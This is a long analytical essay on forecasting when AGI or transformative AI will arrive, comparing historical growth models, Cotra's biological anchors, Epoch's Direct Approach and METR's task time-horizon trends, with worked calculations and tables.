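In rich countries the loop broke around 1880, when families began having fewer children as they grew richer. AI that could replace human workers might restore it, because companies could turn extra output into extra workers by building more AI systems. Some historical evidence supports the loop. The economist Michael Kremer found that, among five regions long isolated from one another, those with more people in 10,000 BCE had more advanced technology by 1500. But there are only five cases, and other differences between the regions could explain some of the ranking.

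Davidson gave a probability above 10% that world output will grow by 30% in a single year before 2100. To get this, Davidson multiplied a probability above 30% that sufficiently advanced AI arrives in time by a probability above one third that it then causes such growth. A forecaster can't use the result as evidence about when AI will arrive, because the calculation already assumes a probability that it arrives in time. Davidson also thought economic trends in 2021 made explosive growth unlikely within 20 years.

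The Foundation for American Innovation's *The limits to explosive growth* objects that small changes in the returns to capital completely change what these models predict. If returns diminish even slightly, growth eventually settles down, and if they increase, growth accelerates without limit. That is true when capital is the only input that grows, but if research grows too, growth can accelerate despite slightly diminishing returns to capital. Suppose that a 1% rise in capital, including AI workers, raises output by 0.9%, and that a 1% rise in research effort eventually raises productivity by 0.3%. In a simple model where research grows with the economy, growth still accelerates because the two figures add up to more than 1. The objection is stronger if people still have to do some essential tasks, since extra AI workers would then add much less.

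Together, these models make it hard to rule out another acceleration just because growth has been steady for a century, but they give little reason to expect one in any particular decade.

### Fission, flight and sudden jumps

In 1933 Ernest Rutherford, who had discovered the atomic nucleus, dismissed the idea of getting power from atoms as "moonshine". Chemists in Berlin split uranium five years later, and the United States tested an atomic bomb in 1945. Wilbur Wright recalled telling his brother Orville in 1901 that people would not fly for fifty years, but the brothers flew in December 1903.

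These cases show that experts can be badly wrong just before a breakthrough, even one they are about to make themselves. So AI researchers' doubts that AGI is close don't prove that it is far away. But the cases don't show how often experts are this wrong, because people remember them for the error. Suppose that experts dismissed 200 technologies as decades away and six arrived within five years. A book of famous mistakes would describe only those six, even though they made up just 3% of the dismissals.

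Comparisons with earlier technologies also depend on what caused the earlier jumps. Over about a thousand years, explosives went from half the strength of TNT to twice its strength, and then the first nuclear weapons were about 4,500 times as strong as TNT. Grace (2020), in *Discontinuous progress in history*, links the jump to a newly discovered source of energy, a chain reaction that needs a minimum mass of material, and a project that cost about $23 billion in 2018 money. AI has the investment, but it is unclear what would correspond to the new source of energy.

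Flight is a more useful comparison. Aircraft flew faster and further each year, but they could not affect the record for the fastest Atlantic crossing until one could fly about 1,600 miles without stopping. In 1919 one did, at roughly four times the speed of the fastest liners, so the record jumped even though aircraft had improved gradually. Some AI milestones have a similar threshold. An AI that can do 95% of a programmer's work is not an Automated Coder, so gradual progress on the last 5% could make the milestone seem to arrive suddenly.

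AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially updated in 2020) is a better source for a rate. It measures each jump by how many years of progress, at the previous pace, arrived early. For example, if a metric rises by two units a year and then gains 200 units in five years, it has made 100 years of progress in five, a jump of 95 years.

Of the 38 trends examined, 20 had at least one jump of more than ten years, and 15 had at least one of more than a hundred. In 12 trends, or 32%, a jump of more than a hundred years also stood out clearly from the earlier pattern. These clear cases all came from ten events, including the first transatlantic telegraph and the first intercontinental missile.

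The researchers looked for trends that were likely to contain jumps, so 32% is a loose upper bound for technology in general. It also covers the whole period studied for each trend, which was sometimes thousands of years. The average trend had about 0.001 large, clear jumps a year, or a 1% chance per decade. That rate may be too low for modern technology because some series include long ancient periods with little data. About one in 70 new data points (1.4%) was a jump of this kind.

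Neither of the two AI cases contained a jump of even ten years' progress. One was the rating of the best chess programs from 1984 to 2018. The other was the 2012 success of AlexNet, an image-recognition system, although the researchers had only two earlier years of results to compare it with.

The size of a technological jump depends on the measure used and the trend it is compared with. Nuclear weapons were about 7,000 years ahead of the earlier trend in explosive power per unit of weight, but there is no clear evidence of a jump in power per dollar. The steamship *Great Eastern*, launched in 1858, was about 400 years ahead of an exponential trend in ship size but only 11 to 13 years ahead of an accelerating one. A forecaster who extrapolates AI progress should therefore give a small probability to a very large jump and a larger probability to a jump of a few years, which could still change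 an AGI forecast considerably.

### Electricity and "AI as Normal Technology"

The usual comparison with electricity is about what happens after a technology exists. New York and London had power stations by 1881, but according to History News Network, an observer in 1900 would have found little evidence that electricity was making businesses more efficient. Electricity supplied 5% of power in 1900, 53% in 1920 and 78% in 1930, according to Inc42's *AI And Electricity*. Productivity in American manufacturing grew by more than 5% a year during the 1920s.

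*From Shafts to Wires* (Devine, 1983) describes how electric motors changed factories. A steam engine drove all the machines through shafts and belts, so owners built several floors around it. Replacing the engine with one large electric motor changed little. Factories gained much more when each machine had its own motor, because owners could then arrange the machines to suit the work. *Computer and Dynamo* (David, 1989) uses this history to explain why computers had not yet raised productivity.

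If AI followed electricity's schedule, with ChatGPT's release in 2022 as the equivalent of the first power stations, the productivity boom would begin in the early 2060s. But electricity is a single case, and people chose it for comparison partly because it was slow. The mechanism behind its delay applies well to AI that needs managers to reorganise work around it, but less well to AI that could do the reorganising itself.

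Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, made the most influential version of this argument in their April 2025 essay "AI as Normal Technology". In a follow-up, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), they explain that they expect slow social effects even if capabilities advance rapidly. Developers have to turn a model into a useful product, people have to learn to use it, and organisations and laws have to change. Each stage limits the overall speed, and a better model removes few of these limits. They therefore told readers disappointed by GPT-5 not to treat its release as support for the normal-technology view, or a breakthrough as evidence against it.

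If Narayanan and Kapoor are right, transformative AI could arrive long after AGI, but their comparison with electricity gives no reason to change a forecast of AGI itself. They make separate claims about capability, including that in 2025 AI was nowhere near improving itself without people and that it would not meaningfully outperform trained teams at forecasting elections. The history of electricity can't support either claim. They also accept that their whole thesis is more likely to be wrong if AI learns to improve itself, so METR's reports of faster research at Anthropic are relevant.

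Generative AI has been adopted much faster than electricity was. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* found that it had reached nearly 53% of the population within three years, faster than personal computers or the internet, and that 88% of organisations were using AI. Narayanan and Kapoor respond to figures like these by arguing that having access to a technology is different from reorganising work around it. Nearly a year after ChatGPT gained models that reason before answering, fewer than 1% of its users were using them on a given day. Radiology is another example of this difference. In 2016 the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said that hospitals should stop training radiologists, but the Mayo Clinic, which uses more than 250 AI models, has since increased its number of radiologists by 55%, according to the British magazine Prospect.

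The productivity evidence in the 2026 review by Sarma and colleagues is mixed, and most of it predates the current models. Consultants using GPT-4 did more and better work on tasks within its abilities and worse work on tasks outside them. In a 2025 trial by METR, experienced programmers took 19% longer with AI tools, although they believed the tools had made them faster. A Danish study found that AI had hardly any effect on the labor market through early 2024.

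These results don't show how long the gap will be. Economists who expect a large effect often predict a "productivity J-curve", in which companies spend years on training and reorganisation before the gains appear. Weak early results are therefore likely whether or not AI eventually transforms the economy, so their Bayes factor is close to 1. Evidence on whether companies with much more capable AI still take years to reorganise would be more informative.

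### Whose comparison is neutral?

Forecasters say they are taking the outside view when they rely on the record of similar cases instead of the details of the current one. The term is less neutral than it sounds, because Hanson can claim it and so can Narayanan and Kapoor. Hanson's history suggests an economy that doubles in weeks, while Narayanan and Kapoor offer a "historically grounded default" in which change takes decades. Other forecasters compare AI with the human brain or with evolution. This is another form of the reference class problem, in which forecasters must choose between theories of history instead of base rates.

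In a 2008 debate with the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, Hanson used the earlier growth transitions to judge how AI might change the economy. Yudkowsky replied that the outside view works when the new case has the same causes as the old ones, as when students predict how long an essay will take from how long their previous ones took. He thought that AI able to improve its own design differed too much from farming or industry for their history to guide forecasts about it.

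In 2021 Kokotajlo suggested that forecasters stop using the term "outside view" and name the actual method instead. People had begun to apply the term to trend extrapolation, deference to experts and even a general suspicion of strange conclusions, although the evidence for the outside view mostly concerned predictions from well-chosen reference classes. Naming the method makes disagreements easier to follow, because a critic can then challenge the mechanism or the choice of cases. The essay *AI is Not Normal Technology*, for example, argues that superintelligent AI would be too different from earlier technologies for the comparison to hold.

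Davidson shows that a forecast of explosive growth can easily look either bold or conservative. It seems bold because it implies that AI research will pay off far better than the past century's research did. But it also implies that the older pattern of accelerating growth will return once the supply of workers can grow with output again, which makes it seem conservative.

Narayanan and Kapoor warn against combining their view with that of *AI 2027*, because the two depend on different ideas about cause and effect and a mixture might be inconsistent. That is a good reason not to blend them into one story, but a forecaster can still give each its own probability.

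Suppose AGI has just arrived, and a forecaster is estimating the chance that world economic growth will become ten times faster within ten years. They might put it at 10% if electricity is the right comparison and 60% if AI workers restart the old growth loop. With equal weight on each comparison, the estimate is 35%. Suppose companies then reorganise around AI at a speed that is three times as likely under the second comparison as under the first. The weights become 25% and 75%, and the estimate rises to about 48%. These numbers are invented, but they show the practical advantage of keeping both comparisons, since a forecaster who had put all their weight on electricity would still be at 10%.

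## Anchoring the date to computing power

Comparisons with earlier technologies can leave a date uncertain by decades. To narrow the range, some forecasters choose a quantity that grows at a measurable rate, estimate how much of it transformative AI needs, and calculate when developers will have that much. They usually choose training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). Training GPT-3 in 2020 took about 10²³ FLOP.

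The calculation has four steps:

1. Choose a level of compute that would be enough to train the system with the algorithms of some base year.
2. Because nobody knows the right level, spread the probability over a range of levels.
3. Project how much developers will spend on their largest training run, how many FLOP a dollar will buy, and how much further better algorithms will make each FLOP go. Multiplying the three gives effective compute.
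4. For each year, add up the probability on all the levels that effective compute has passed.

If R is the requirement and E(t) is effective compute in year t, the forecast is

P(arrival by t) = P(R ≤ E(t)).

Anchoring the date to computing power assumes that compute is the main obstacle, so that developers who can afford enough of it will soon build the system. Epoch AI's *Grokking Bioanchors*, a guide to the best-known forecast of this kind, gives some reasons to believe this. Many of the methods behind modern AI were decades old before researchers had enough compute to make them competitive, and models have improved fairly predictably as developers trained them with more compute.

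### How fast a gap closes

For a single requirement, the waiting time is

years = log₁₀(R / E) / log₁₀(m),

where m is the factor by which effective compute grows each year. Suppose the requirement is a thousand times what developers have today, a gap of three orders of magnitude. If effective compute grows tenfold a year, the gap closes in three years. If growth falls to a tenth of an order of magnitude a year, or about 26%, it takes thirty.

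The growth rate also determines how far an error in the requirement shifts the date. If the true requirement is ten times higher than the forecaster thought, the date is one year later under fast growth and ten years later under slow growth.

### Cotra's biological anchors

In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at Open Philanthropy, circulated a draft report that estimated the compute requirement by comparison with the human brain. She asked when a developer could afford to train a "transformative model", a single model whose copies would together count as transformative AI. The brain shows that general intelligence is possible, but it is unclear what counts as the compute that "trained" it. Cotra used six answers, which she called biological anchors.

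| Anchor | What sets the requirement | Median, in FLOP with 2020 algorithms | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | Computation in one brain from birth to age 32 | 10²⁸ | 5% |
| Neural network, short tasks | A brain-sized model learning from examples of 1 to 1,000 seconds | 10³² | 15% |
| Neural network, medium tasks | The same, with examples of about 17 minutes to 12 days | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
| Neural network, long tasks | The same, with examples of 12 days to 32 years | 10³⁷ | 20% |
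| Genome | A model with as many parameters as the human genome has bytes | 10³³ | 10% |
| Evolution | Computation in all nervous systems since the first neurons | 10⁴¹ | 10% |

The last 10% went to the possibility that all six figures were much too low.

Cotra raised the lifetime figure above a direct estimate of the brain's computation, partly because human inventions are usually less efficient than their natural equivalents. The direct estimate also implied that some existing systems had a good chance of being transformative, which they plainly weren't. For the evolution figure, she assumed that about 10²¹ ancestors were alive at any time and that the average one had the computing power of a nematode worm.

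The neural-network anchors use the brain's speed instead of its history. They assume that a transformative model will perform about as many operations as a brain while processing what a person takes in during one second. For a language model, that is three or four words. Cotra estimated the model's number of parameters (its adjustable internal values) from the ratio in existing networks, and used scaling laws to estimate how many training examples a model of that size needs. The total is then

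operations per second of experience × seconds per example × number of examples.

The middle term is the "effective horizon length", the amount of data it takes to tell whether a small change has made the model better or worse. If the model only predicts the next word, one second of data may be enough. Learning a skill whose results appear after months could require a far longer horizon. Cotra considered the horizon length her largest source of uncertainty, and her values for it ranged from one second to a billion seconds.

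Cotra assumed that the price of compute would halve about every two and a half years until it had fallen a millionfold, and that better algorithms would halve the compute needed every two to three years. After 2025, spending on the largest training run would double every two years, up to a limit of 1% of the largest economy's GDP. The model gave an 8% chance of transformative AI before 2030, 47% before 2050 and 78% before 2100. The median was 2052, which she rounded to 2050. She thought these probabilities were too high for the earliest dates, because of obstacles such as regulation, and too low for later ones, because researchers would probably find other routes by then.

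### Actual growth since 2020

Cotra's growth assumptions were much too low. She assumed that effective compute would grow about 2.5 times a year after 2025 (1.41 for spending, 1.32 for hardware and 1.32 for algorithms). John Crox's *Takeoff speeds update* (2025) used Epoch AI's data, in which training compute grew four to five times a year and algorithms became three times as efficient, so effective compute grew about twelvefold a year. Scott Alexander's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026) uses the same source but gives a slightly lower figure of 10.7 times a year (3.6 for compute and 3.0 for algorithms).

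Most of the error came from the estimate of algorithmic progress. Cotra started with the 16-month halving time from the OpenAI image-recognition study described earlier and lengthened it, reasoning that researchers make faster progress on a narrow test they can optimise directly. Later research found that the measured rate varies about tenfold between tasks and is faster on hard tasks, where more improvements remain to be found. Cotra had said she spent less time on this input than on any other.

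The gap formula shows how much the assumed growth rate affects the date. GPT-3's 10²³ FLOP is about 11.5 orders of magnitude below the medium-task anchor. At 2.5 times a year, closing that gap takes 29 years, which gives 2049, close to Cotra's median. Correcting only the rate of algorithmic progress gives 2035, and using the full growth rate of 10.7 times a year gives 2031.

Six years of growth at 10.7 times a year would have brought effective compute to about 10²⁹ FLOP in 2020 terms by the end of 2026. The table gives the number of years from then to each remaining anchor.

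| Anchor | Gap in orders of magnitude | Years at 10× a year | Years at 2.5× a year | Years at 1.26× a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short tasks | 3 | 3 | 8 | 30 |
| Genome | 4 | 4 | 10 | 40 |
| Medium tasks | 5.5 | 5.5 | 14 | 55 |
| Long tasks | 8 | 8 | 20 | 80 |
| Evolution | 12 | 12 | 30 | 120 |

Effective compute has already passed the lifetime anchor without producing transformative AI, so a forecaster using Cotra's weights would remove most of the 5% she gave that anchor and scale up the other weights proportionally.

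Effective compute probably can't keep growing tenfold a year through the whole table. Crox estimated that spending could stay on trend only until around 2030. After that, each leading company would need hundreds of billions of dollars for data centers to train the next generation of models, and about as much again to serve them to customers. If growth stays tenfold until the end of 2030 and then drops to 1.26-fold a year, effective compute still reaches the short-task anchor in 2029, but it reaches the medium-task anchor at the end of 2045 instead of in 2032. A compute-based forecast should therefore often have a high hazard rate during the spending boom and a lower one afterwards.

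Chip supply was still growing quickly in late 2026. Epoch AI estimated in November that the computing power of the AI chips Broadcom shipped had doubled in one quarter. But Broadcom is only one supplier, and companies also use these chips for experiments and for serving customers, so shipments are a poor measure of the size of the largest training run.

### Cotra's revisions

In *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines*, Cotra (2022) moved her median for transformative AI to 2040 and put its probability at 15% by 2030, 35% by 2036 and 60% by 2050. In 2020 she had given 15% for 2036, so she was treating what she had learned in two years as evidence with a Bayes factor of about three.

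The most important reason was that she lowered her threshold for what a transformative model must be able to do. She had pictured a model that could do nearly everything a remote worker can, especially scientific research. She now thought automating most of the work of AI research would be enough, because faster AI progress would soon produce systems that could do the rest. This also made shorter training tasks more plausible. She had given weight to long tasks mainly because she thought a transformative model would have to learn unfamiliar skills as efficiently as people do. A model that writes code for AI research might not need to. She also gave explicit weight to simply scaling up language models to about the size of a brain.

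Other changes were more mechanical. The report's estimate of how much compute a dollar bought in 2020 was too low by a factor of nearly ten, and its trend lines left out the extra investment that useful AI products would attract. Progress in deep learning had not stalled, and scores on some benchmarks had risen faster than forecasters predicted.

Some evidence seemed to favor later dates. A few months before ChatGPT appeared, Cotra was surprised that companies had not found more valuable commercial uses for language models. The 2022 "Chinchilla" scaling law showed developers how to get better models from the same compute by using smaller models and more data, but it raised the estimated compute requirement because the anchors fix the model's size by comparison with the brain. One reader objected that a more efficient way to train models should never delay AI, since developers could still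 use the old method. The objection seems right, and it exposes a weakness in fixing the model's size in advance.

The probabilities also implied that the chance of arrival would fall from 3.75 percentage points a year between 2036 and 2040 to one point a year in the 2040s. When a commenter questioned this drop, Cotra replied that the spending boom could not last. Another reader pointed out that nobody could be sure it would end around 2040.

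By 2026 Cotra was working at METR and giving much earlier dates. In January she published her predictions for the year on the blog Planned Obsolescence, including a 10% chance that AI research would be almost fully automated and a 5% chance of AI that dominates top human experts. The blog's *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (2026) reports that within two months she considered her software engineering forecasts much too conservative.

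### Epoch's Direct Approach

The compute requirement can also be estimated from scaling laws instead of from the brain. In *Scaling transformative autoregressive models*, Barnett and Besiroglu (2023) use these laws to estimate how much compute a model would need before an expert could no longer tell its work from a person's, a method Epoch calls the Direct Approach. They argue that if nobody can tell a model's scientific papers from good human ones, the model must be at least as competent as the people who wrote the human papers.

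Developers train language models to predict the next token, a word or piece of a word, and the loss measures how badly a model does this. The Chinchilla scaling law has the form

L = E + A/Nᵅ + B/Dᵝ,

where N is the number of parameters, D is the amount of training data, and the other letters on the right are constants fitted to experiments. E is the loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and data. Barnett and Besiroglu interpret the excess, L − E, as a measure of how far the model's text differs from human text.

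Imagine a judge who reads a text one token at a time and starts with even odds on whether a person or a model wrote it. Each token multiplies the odds by a Bayes factor, whose logarithm averages L − E in favor of the right answer. To reach 90% confidence, the judge needs about

k = s × 0.8 ln 9 / (L − E)

tokens. Here s is the "slowdown", the number of times more text a human judge needs than a perfect one. If the excess loss is 0.01, a perfect judge needs about 176 tokens, while a human with a slowdown of 50 needs about 8,800. In the paper's chess example, a grandmaster needs 250 moves to recognise a model's play. Hardly any games last that long, so the model probably plays at least as well as a grandmaster.

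The forecaster then chooses how long a text the model must be able to write without being detected, finds the loss this implies, and uses the scaling law to convert that loss into compute. Barnett and Besiroglu gave ranges of roughly 10 to 290 for the slowdown and 3,000 to 142,000 tokens for the length. The middle of both ranges and the published Chinchilla constants give roughly 10³⁵ FLOP, fairly close to Cotra's medium-task anchor.

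This agreement is less impressive than it looks. With those constants, a tenfold increase in length requires about three million times as much compute, so moving either guess from one end of its range to the other changes the answer by about ten orders of magnitude. Barnett and Besiroglu's distribution is about as wide as that of biological anchors, which they criticised for covering more than twenty orders of magnitude. Their distribution also put noticeable probability on amounts of compute that developers had already used, and they had to correct for this. The advantage of their method is that researchers can narrow one of the guesses by measuring how much text people need to tell a model's writing from a human's.

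The result is also an upper bound, because a model can be competent without resembling a person, as Go programs are. *Review of Epoch's Scaling transformative autoregressive models* (Sempere, 2023) describes it as a forecast of an upper bound on the compute needed, conditional on scaling laws continuing to hold. The bound may still be too low. A commenter on *A proposed method for forecasting AI* objected that E is only the limit for one type of model trained in one way on one set of data, and need not correspond to human text. If a better type of model could achieve a lower loss, L − E understates how easily a judge could detect the current one, and the true requirement is higher.

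Forecasters can also accept a model's inputs but reject its conclusion. *XPT forecasts on some Direct Approach model inputs* reran Epoch's model with predictions from a forecasting tournament. The model still implied transformative AI by 2070, although the tournament's participants had put the probability of this below 20%. They evidently doubted that compute alone would be enough. Epoch presents the dates from its *Direct Approach Interactive Model* as illustrations of what extrapolation implies, not as its authors' overall views.

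### The dispute over biological comparisons

Yudkowsky rejected Cotra's method in "Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines: The Trick That Never Works". He argued that brains and computers use computation so differently that the amount a brain uses doesn't constrain the amount a computer needs. He also expected new methods to make the calculation irrelevant, much as no amount of money could have bought an airplane in 1900. Alexander's 2022 review of the dispute notes that this argument favors earlier dates, because a new method could make AI much easier to build at any time.

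Defenders reply that Cotra was asking whether a brute-force method would work at a scale that companies could eventually afford, which doesn't require brains and neural networks to learn in the same way. Her answer gives a rough upper limit on the compute needed. Karnofsky adds on his blog, Cold Takes, that some of her conclusions hardly depend on the anchors. Within this century, developers would go from having too little compute to run a model the size of a human brain to having as much as even quite conservative estimates require. This is a good defence of the claim that transformative AI could arrive this century, but a weaker defence of a 2052 median, because if the anchors give an upper limit, the forecast should have put more probability on earlier dates.

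Critics also objected to averaging such different anchors. Averaging is sound if the anchors are rival hypotheses and one of them is roughly right. David Roodman, whose growth model appeared in the previous section, mainly criticized the draft's "ecumenical" approach in his 2020 review, *Roodman's thoughts on biological anchors*. *Contra Alexander's Half-Defence of Bio Anchors*, a 2026 reply, argues that the nematode calculation should have made it clear to everyone that the estimates were unrealistic. Rough estimates work when the individual errors are small. Five inputs that are each off by a factor of two typically produce a total error of less than a factor of five, but Cotra's horizon length could have been off by a factor of millions.

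Alexander answers that the highest and lowest anchors cancel out, and that the most plausible one, a brain-sized model learning tasks that take hours to days, gives almost the same date by itself. The median depends far more on the anchors' weights, which were a matter of judgment, than on how extreme the highest and lowest anchors are, so an implausible figure for evolution had little effect on it.

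Alexander also considers the short-task anchor refuted, because AI systems can already do tasks that take people far longer than a few seconds. That seems to confuse the length of the tasks a model can do with Cotra's horizon, which is the length of the examples it needs in training. A model trained on short examples might still learn to complete long tasks. On the figures above, effective compute has not yet reached the short-task anchor.

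### Run-time compute and new training methods

A more practical problem is that developers have found uses for compute other than training a larger basic model. Since 2024 they have trained models to reason at length before answering, which improves their answers but uses more compute each time the model runs. They also rely more on reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many solutions and the training process rewards the successful ones. According to *Contra Alexander's Half-Defence*, GPT-5 used about 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP in training, only two or three times as much as GPT-4, whereas earlier generations each used about a hundred times as much as the one before. Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) took this as some evidence that OpenAI expected better returns from reinforcement learning than from a larger basic model.

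The reply to Alexander argues that this is just the sort of change Yudkowsky predicted. Alexander accepts that it sped up progress but considers it too small to count as a new paradigm when the calculation covers twelve orders of magnitude. A commenter on the reply adds that long reasoning soon becomes more expensive than hiring a person, so it can't replace larger training runs indefinitely. 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* likewise concludes that the gains from run-time compute were smaller than people had believed.

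Even a limited gain of this kind matters when the gap is three orders of magnitude instead of twelve. If reasoning at run time has the same effect as 30 times more training compute, it closes half of the three-order gap, and a forecaster who counts only training FLOP will predict too late a date. Sarma and colleagues argue more generally that the amount of an input does not determine what a system can do. They add that outsiders often can't verify the amounts.

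### What survived of the method

The reply to Alexander concludes that Cotra's forecast was bad and Yudkowsky's much better. Neither forecast has resolved yet, and Yudkowsky gave few numbers apart from a not entirely serious even-odds bet on 2030. But Cotra's growth assumptions have clearly proved wrong. Her defenders point out that readers could find the mistake because she had written down every assumption. The blogger Nostalgebraist had already noticed that her rate of algorithmic progress rested on a single paper, and Marius Hobbhahn of the research group Apollo Research argued in 2022 that algorithms were improving faster than she assumed. Hobbhahn also thought the model was overconfident because it used fixed growth rates instead of distributions. That criticism has held up well, since treating the growth rates as uncertain would have put the probability of transformative AI before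 2030 above 8%.

Changing the growth rates does not always move the date as much as it does in the simple gap calculation. Crox updated a 2023 model by Davidson, which included AI's contribution to its own progress and predicted full automation of the economy in about 2040. Epoch's growth rates alone moved that date to late 2034. Crox reached late 2028 only by also assuming that the AI systems of 2024 could already automate 2.5% of AI research, which cut the compute requirement from 10³⁶ to 2 × 10³² FLOP. His mean was 2030 after he allowed for slower growth in spending and a range of scenarios. The 2.5% was a judgment based on limited evidence, so the requirement remained as important as the growth rate.

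More recent forecasters mostly keep the calculation but no longer base it on biology. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) explains that the AI Futures Project's model originally set the effective compute needed for an Automated Coder using METR's measurements of the length of coding tasks that AI systems can complete.

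## Extrapolating measured progress to a date

Instead of asking how much computing power AI needs, a forecaster can measure how well AI systems perform and extend the trend. This takes a measure of performance, an estimate of how fast it grows, and a threshold, the level that the forecaster equates with the event. If the measure now stands at H₀, doubles every d months and has to reach H*, then n = log₂(H*/H₀) doublings remain and the wait is

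T = d × n.

Errors in the growth rate and in the threshold both carry over into the date. If they are independent and fairly small, the standard deviation of the wait is roughly

σ(T) = √[n²σ(d)² + d²σ(n)²].

Suppose that nine doublings remain and each takes 3.6 months, for a total wait of about 32 months. If the standard deviation is one month for the doubling time and three doublings for the threshold, the standard deviation of the wait is about 14 months. More data could make the estimate of the doubling time more precise, but it would not show which level counts as arrival.

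### METR's time horizon

Forecasters have relied most on METR's time horizon, which rates an AI system by the length of the tasks it can complete, measured by the time a human expert needs. METR introduced the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), using three sets of tasks. One consists of 66 steps that each take a software developer 1 to 30 seconds. The others, HCAST and RE-Bench, contain longer problems in programming, machine learning and cybersecurity, some of which take an expert a full working day.

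METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure. METR pays professionals with about five years' experience to attempt the tasks, and averages the times of those who succeed. An AI agent then tries each task six times, and reviewers check whether it cheated. Finally, METR fits a logistic curve, which predicts the chance of success from the logarithm of the task's length. The curve can be written as

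p(t) = 1 / [1 + (t/h)ᵝ],

where t is the task's length, h is the length at which the agent succeeds half the time, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The 50% horizon is h, and the 80% horizon is h divided by 4^(1/β).

These two horizons are far apart when the curve is shallow. GPT-5's were 2 hours 17 minutes and 25 minutes, according to tdo (2025) in *tdko's Shortform*, a thread on the forum LessWrong. Claude Opus 4.5's were 4 hours 49 minutes and 27 minutes, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*. Opus 4.5's first horizon was therefore more than twice as long as GPT-5's, but its second was only two minutes longer.

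A two-hour horizon refers to how long the tasks take people, and agents usually finish them much faster. The even chance of success is an average across tasks, so the odds on a particular two-hour task can be much higher or lower. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

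The 2025 paper found that the 50% horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and perhaps faster since 2024. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model in the first analysis, had a horizon of just under an hour. Reaching a working month, or 167 hours, would take about 7.4 more doublings. At seven months per doubling, a model would get there in mid-2029. Infobae's *Inteligencia artificial* (2025) reported METR's own range as late 2028 to early 2031.

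In January 2026 METR (2026) released version 1.1, which has more long tasks. The doubling time for the period since 2019 stayed between six and seven months, but the estimate for the period since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131. *METR Time Horizons*, a blog post about the new version, puts the rate for models of 2024 and 2025 at one doubling every 3.5 months, or about tenfold a year. According to Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, METR published another update in November 2026, with a doubling time of about 3.6 months.

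The table shows how far the horizon has moved. Most of the 50% figures come from *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Timothy Lee, 2026). The 80% figures for the two most recent Claude models come from *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* (Todd) and *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam). METR changed its tasks and corrected its analysis over this period, so neighbouring rows are not exactly comparable.

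| Model | Released | 50% horizon | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes | – |
| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes | – |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 2 hours 17 minutes | 25 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 4 hours 49 minutes (upper limit above 20 hours) | 27 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours (interval 5 to 66 hours) | About 1 hour |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | Too long to measure reliably | About 4 hours |
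| GPT-6 Astra | 2026 | About a working week | – |

### Why long horizons are hard to measure

To locate a model's 50% point, METR needs tasks that the model usually fails as well as tasks that it usually completes, and it has been running out of the harder ones. METR (2026) noted in a February progress report that most of the original tasks took people eight hours or less. By spring, the longest task in the set took about 30 hours. Claude Opus 4.6 completed some of the hardest tasks, so few were left that could set an upper limit on its score. The interval for its score, 5 to 66 hours, covers 3.7 doublings, or about 13 months of progress at the recent rate. Lee points out that the score, which many people saw as proof that progress was accelerating, could be a statistical artifact. METR now warns that measurements above 16 hours on this task set are unreliable.

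Long tasks are also expensive to time, because each one means paying an expert for days or weeks of work. METR had timed people on only 5 of the 31 long tasks in version 1.1, and estimated the times for the rest. With so few tasks, choices in the analysis matter more. In March, METR (2026) corrected a curve-fitting mistake. The correction lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20% but affected older models less, so it changed the growth rate as well as the latest value.

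The November update in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) added much longer tasks, but most of the human times for them are estimates. If all the estimates were too high by the same factor, the trend's slope would not change, but the slope would be wrong too if they were further off for longer tasks, as people's guesses about large projects often are.

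The update also included tasks that need judgment, which METR can't score automatically. In one, models designed new AI evaluations for METR's research, and the staff found none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Faisal adds that the staff rated Anthropic's Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" on this task, and that every model had been clearly below the bar a year earlier. There are too few of these judgment tasks to fit a trend.

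### A steady or an accelerating trend

Every doubling takes the same time on an exponential trend, while doublings get shorter on a superexponential one. METR found that an exponential fitted the data up to March 2025 much better than a straight line or a hyperbola, which reaches infinity at a definite date. It also saw no sign of the levelling-off that would justify a logistic trend. But the doubling time has since fallen from about seven months to less than four, which could be a single change of pace around 2024 or part of a continuing acceleration.

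The usual argument for acceleration is that long tasks need general skills, such as planning and noticing one's own mistakes, so an AI that has learned them well enough for a project of several weeks should also manage one of several months. A commenter on Todd's article replied that people don't work this way, since a junior developer who handles multi-week tasks well is not automatically as good as a senior developer at guiding a project for years. The reply shows that longer projects need additional skills, but not that AI will be slow to learn them.

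Progress may also slow. *METR Time Horizons* attributes much of the recent speed to reinforcement learning, which developers could scale up quickly while it used only a small share of their computing power. It predicts a return to seven-month doublings in 2026 or 2027, once that share has become large. METR's November figure shows no slowdown yet.

The table below starts from a 50% horizon of 40 hours in November 2026. In the last column, the first doubling takes 3.6 months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before it, where the 10% is an invented figure.

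| Threshold | Doublings left | One every 7 months | One every 3.6 months | Accelerating from 3.6 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One working month (167 hours) | 2.1 | Early 2028 | Mid-2027 | Mid-2027 |
| One working year (2,000 hours) | 5.6 | Early 2030 | Mid-2028 | Spring 2028 |
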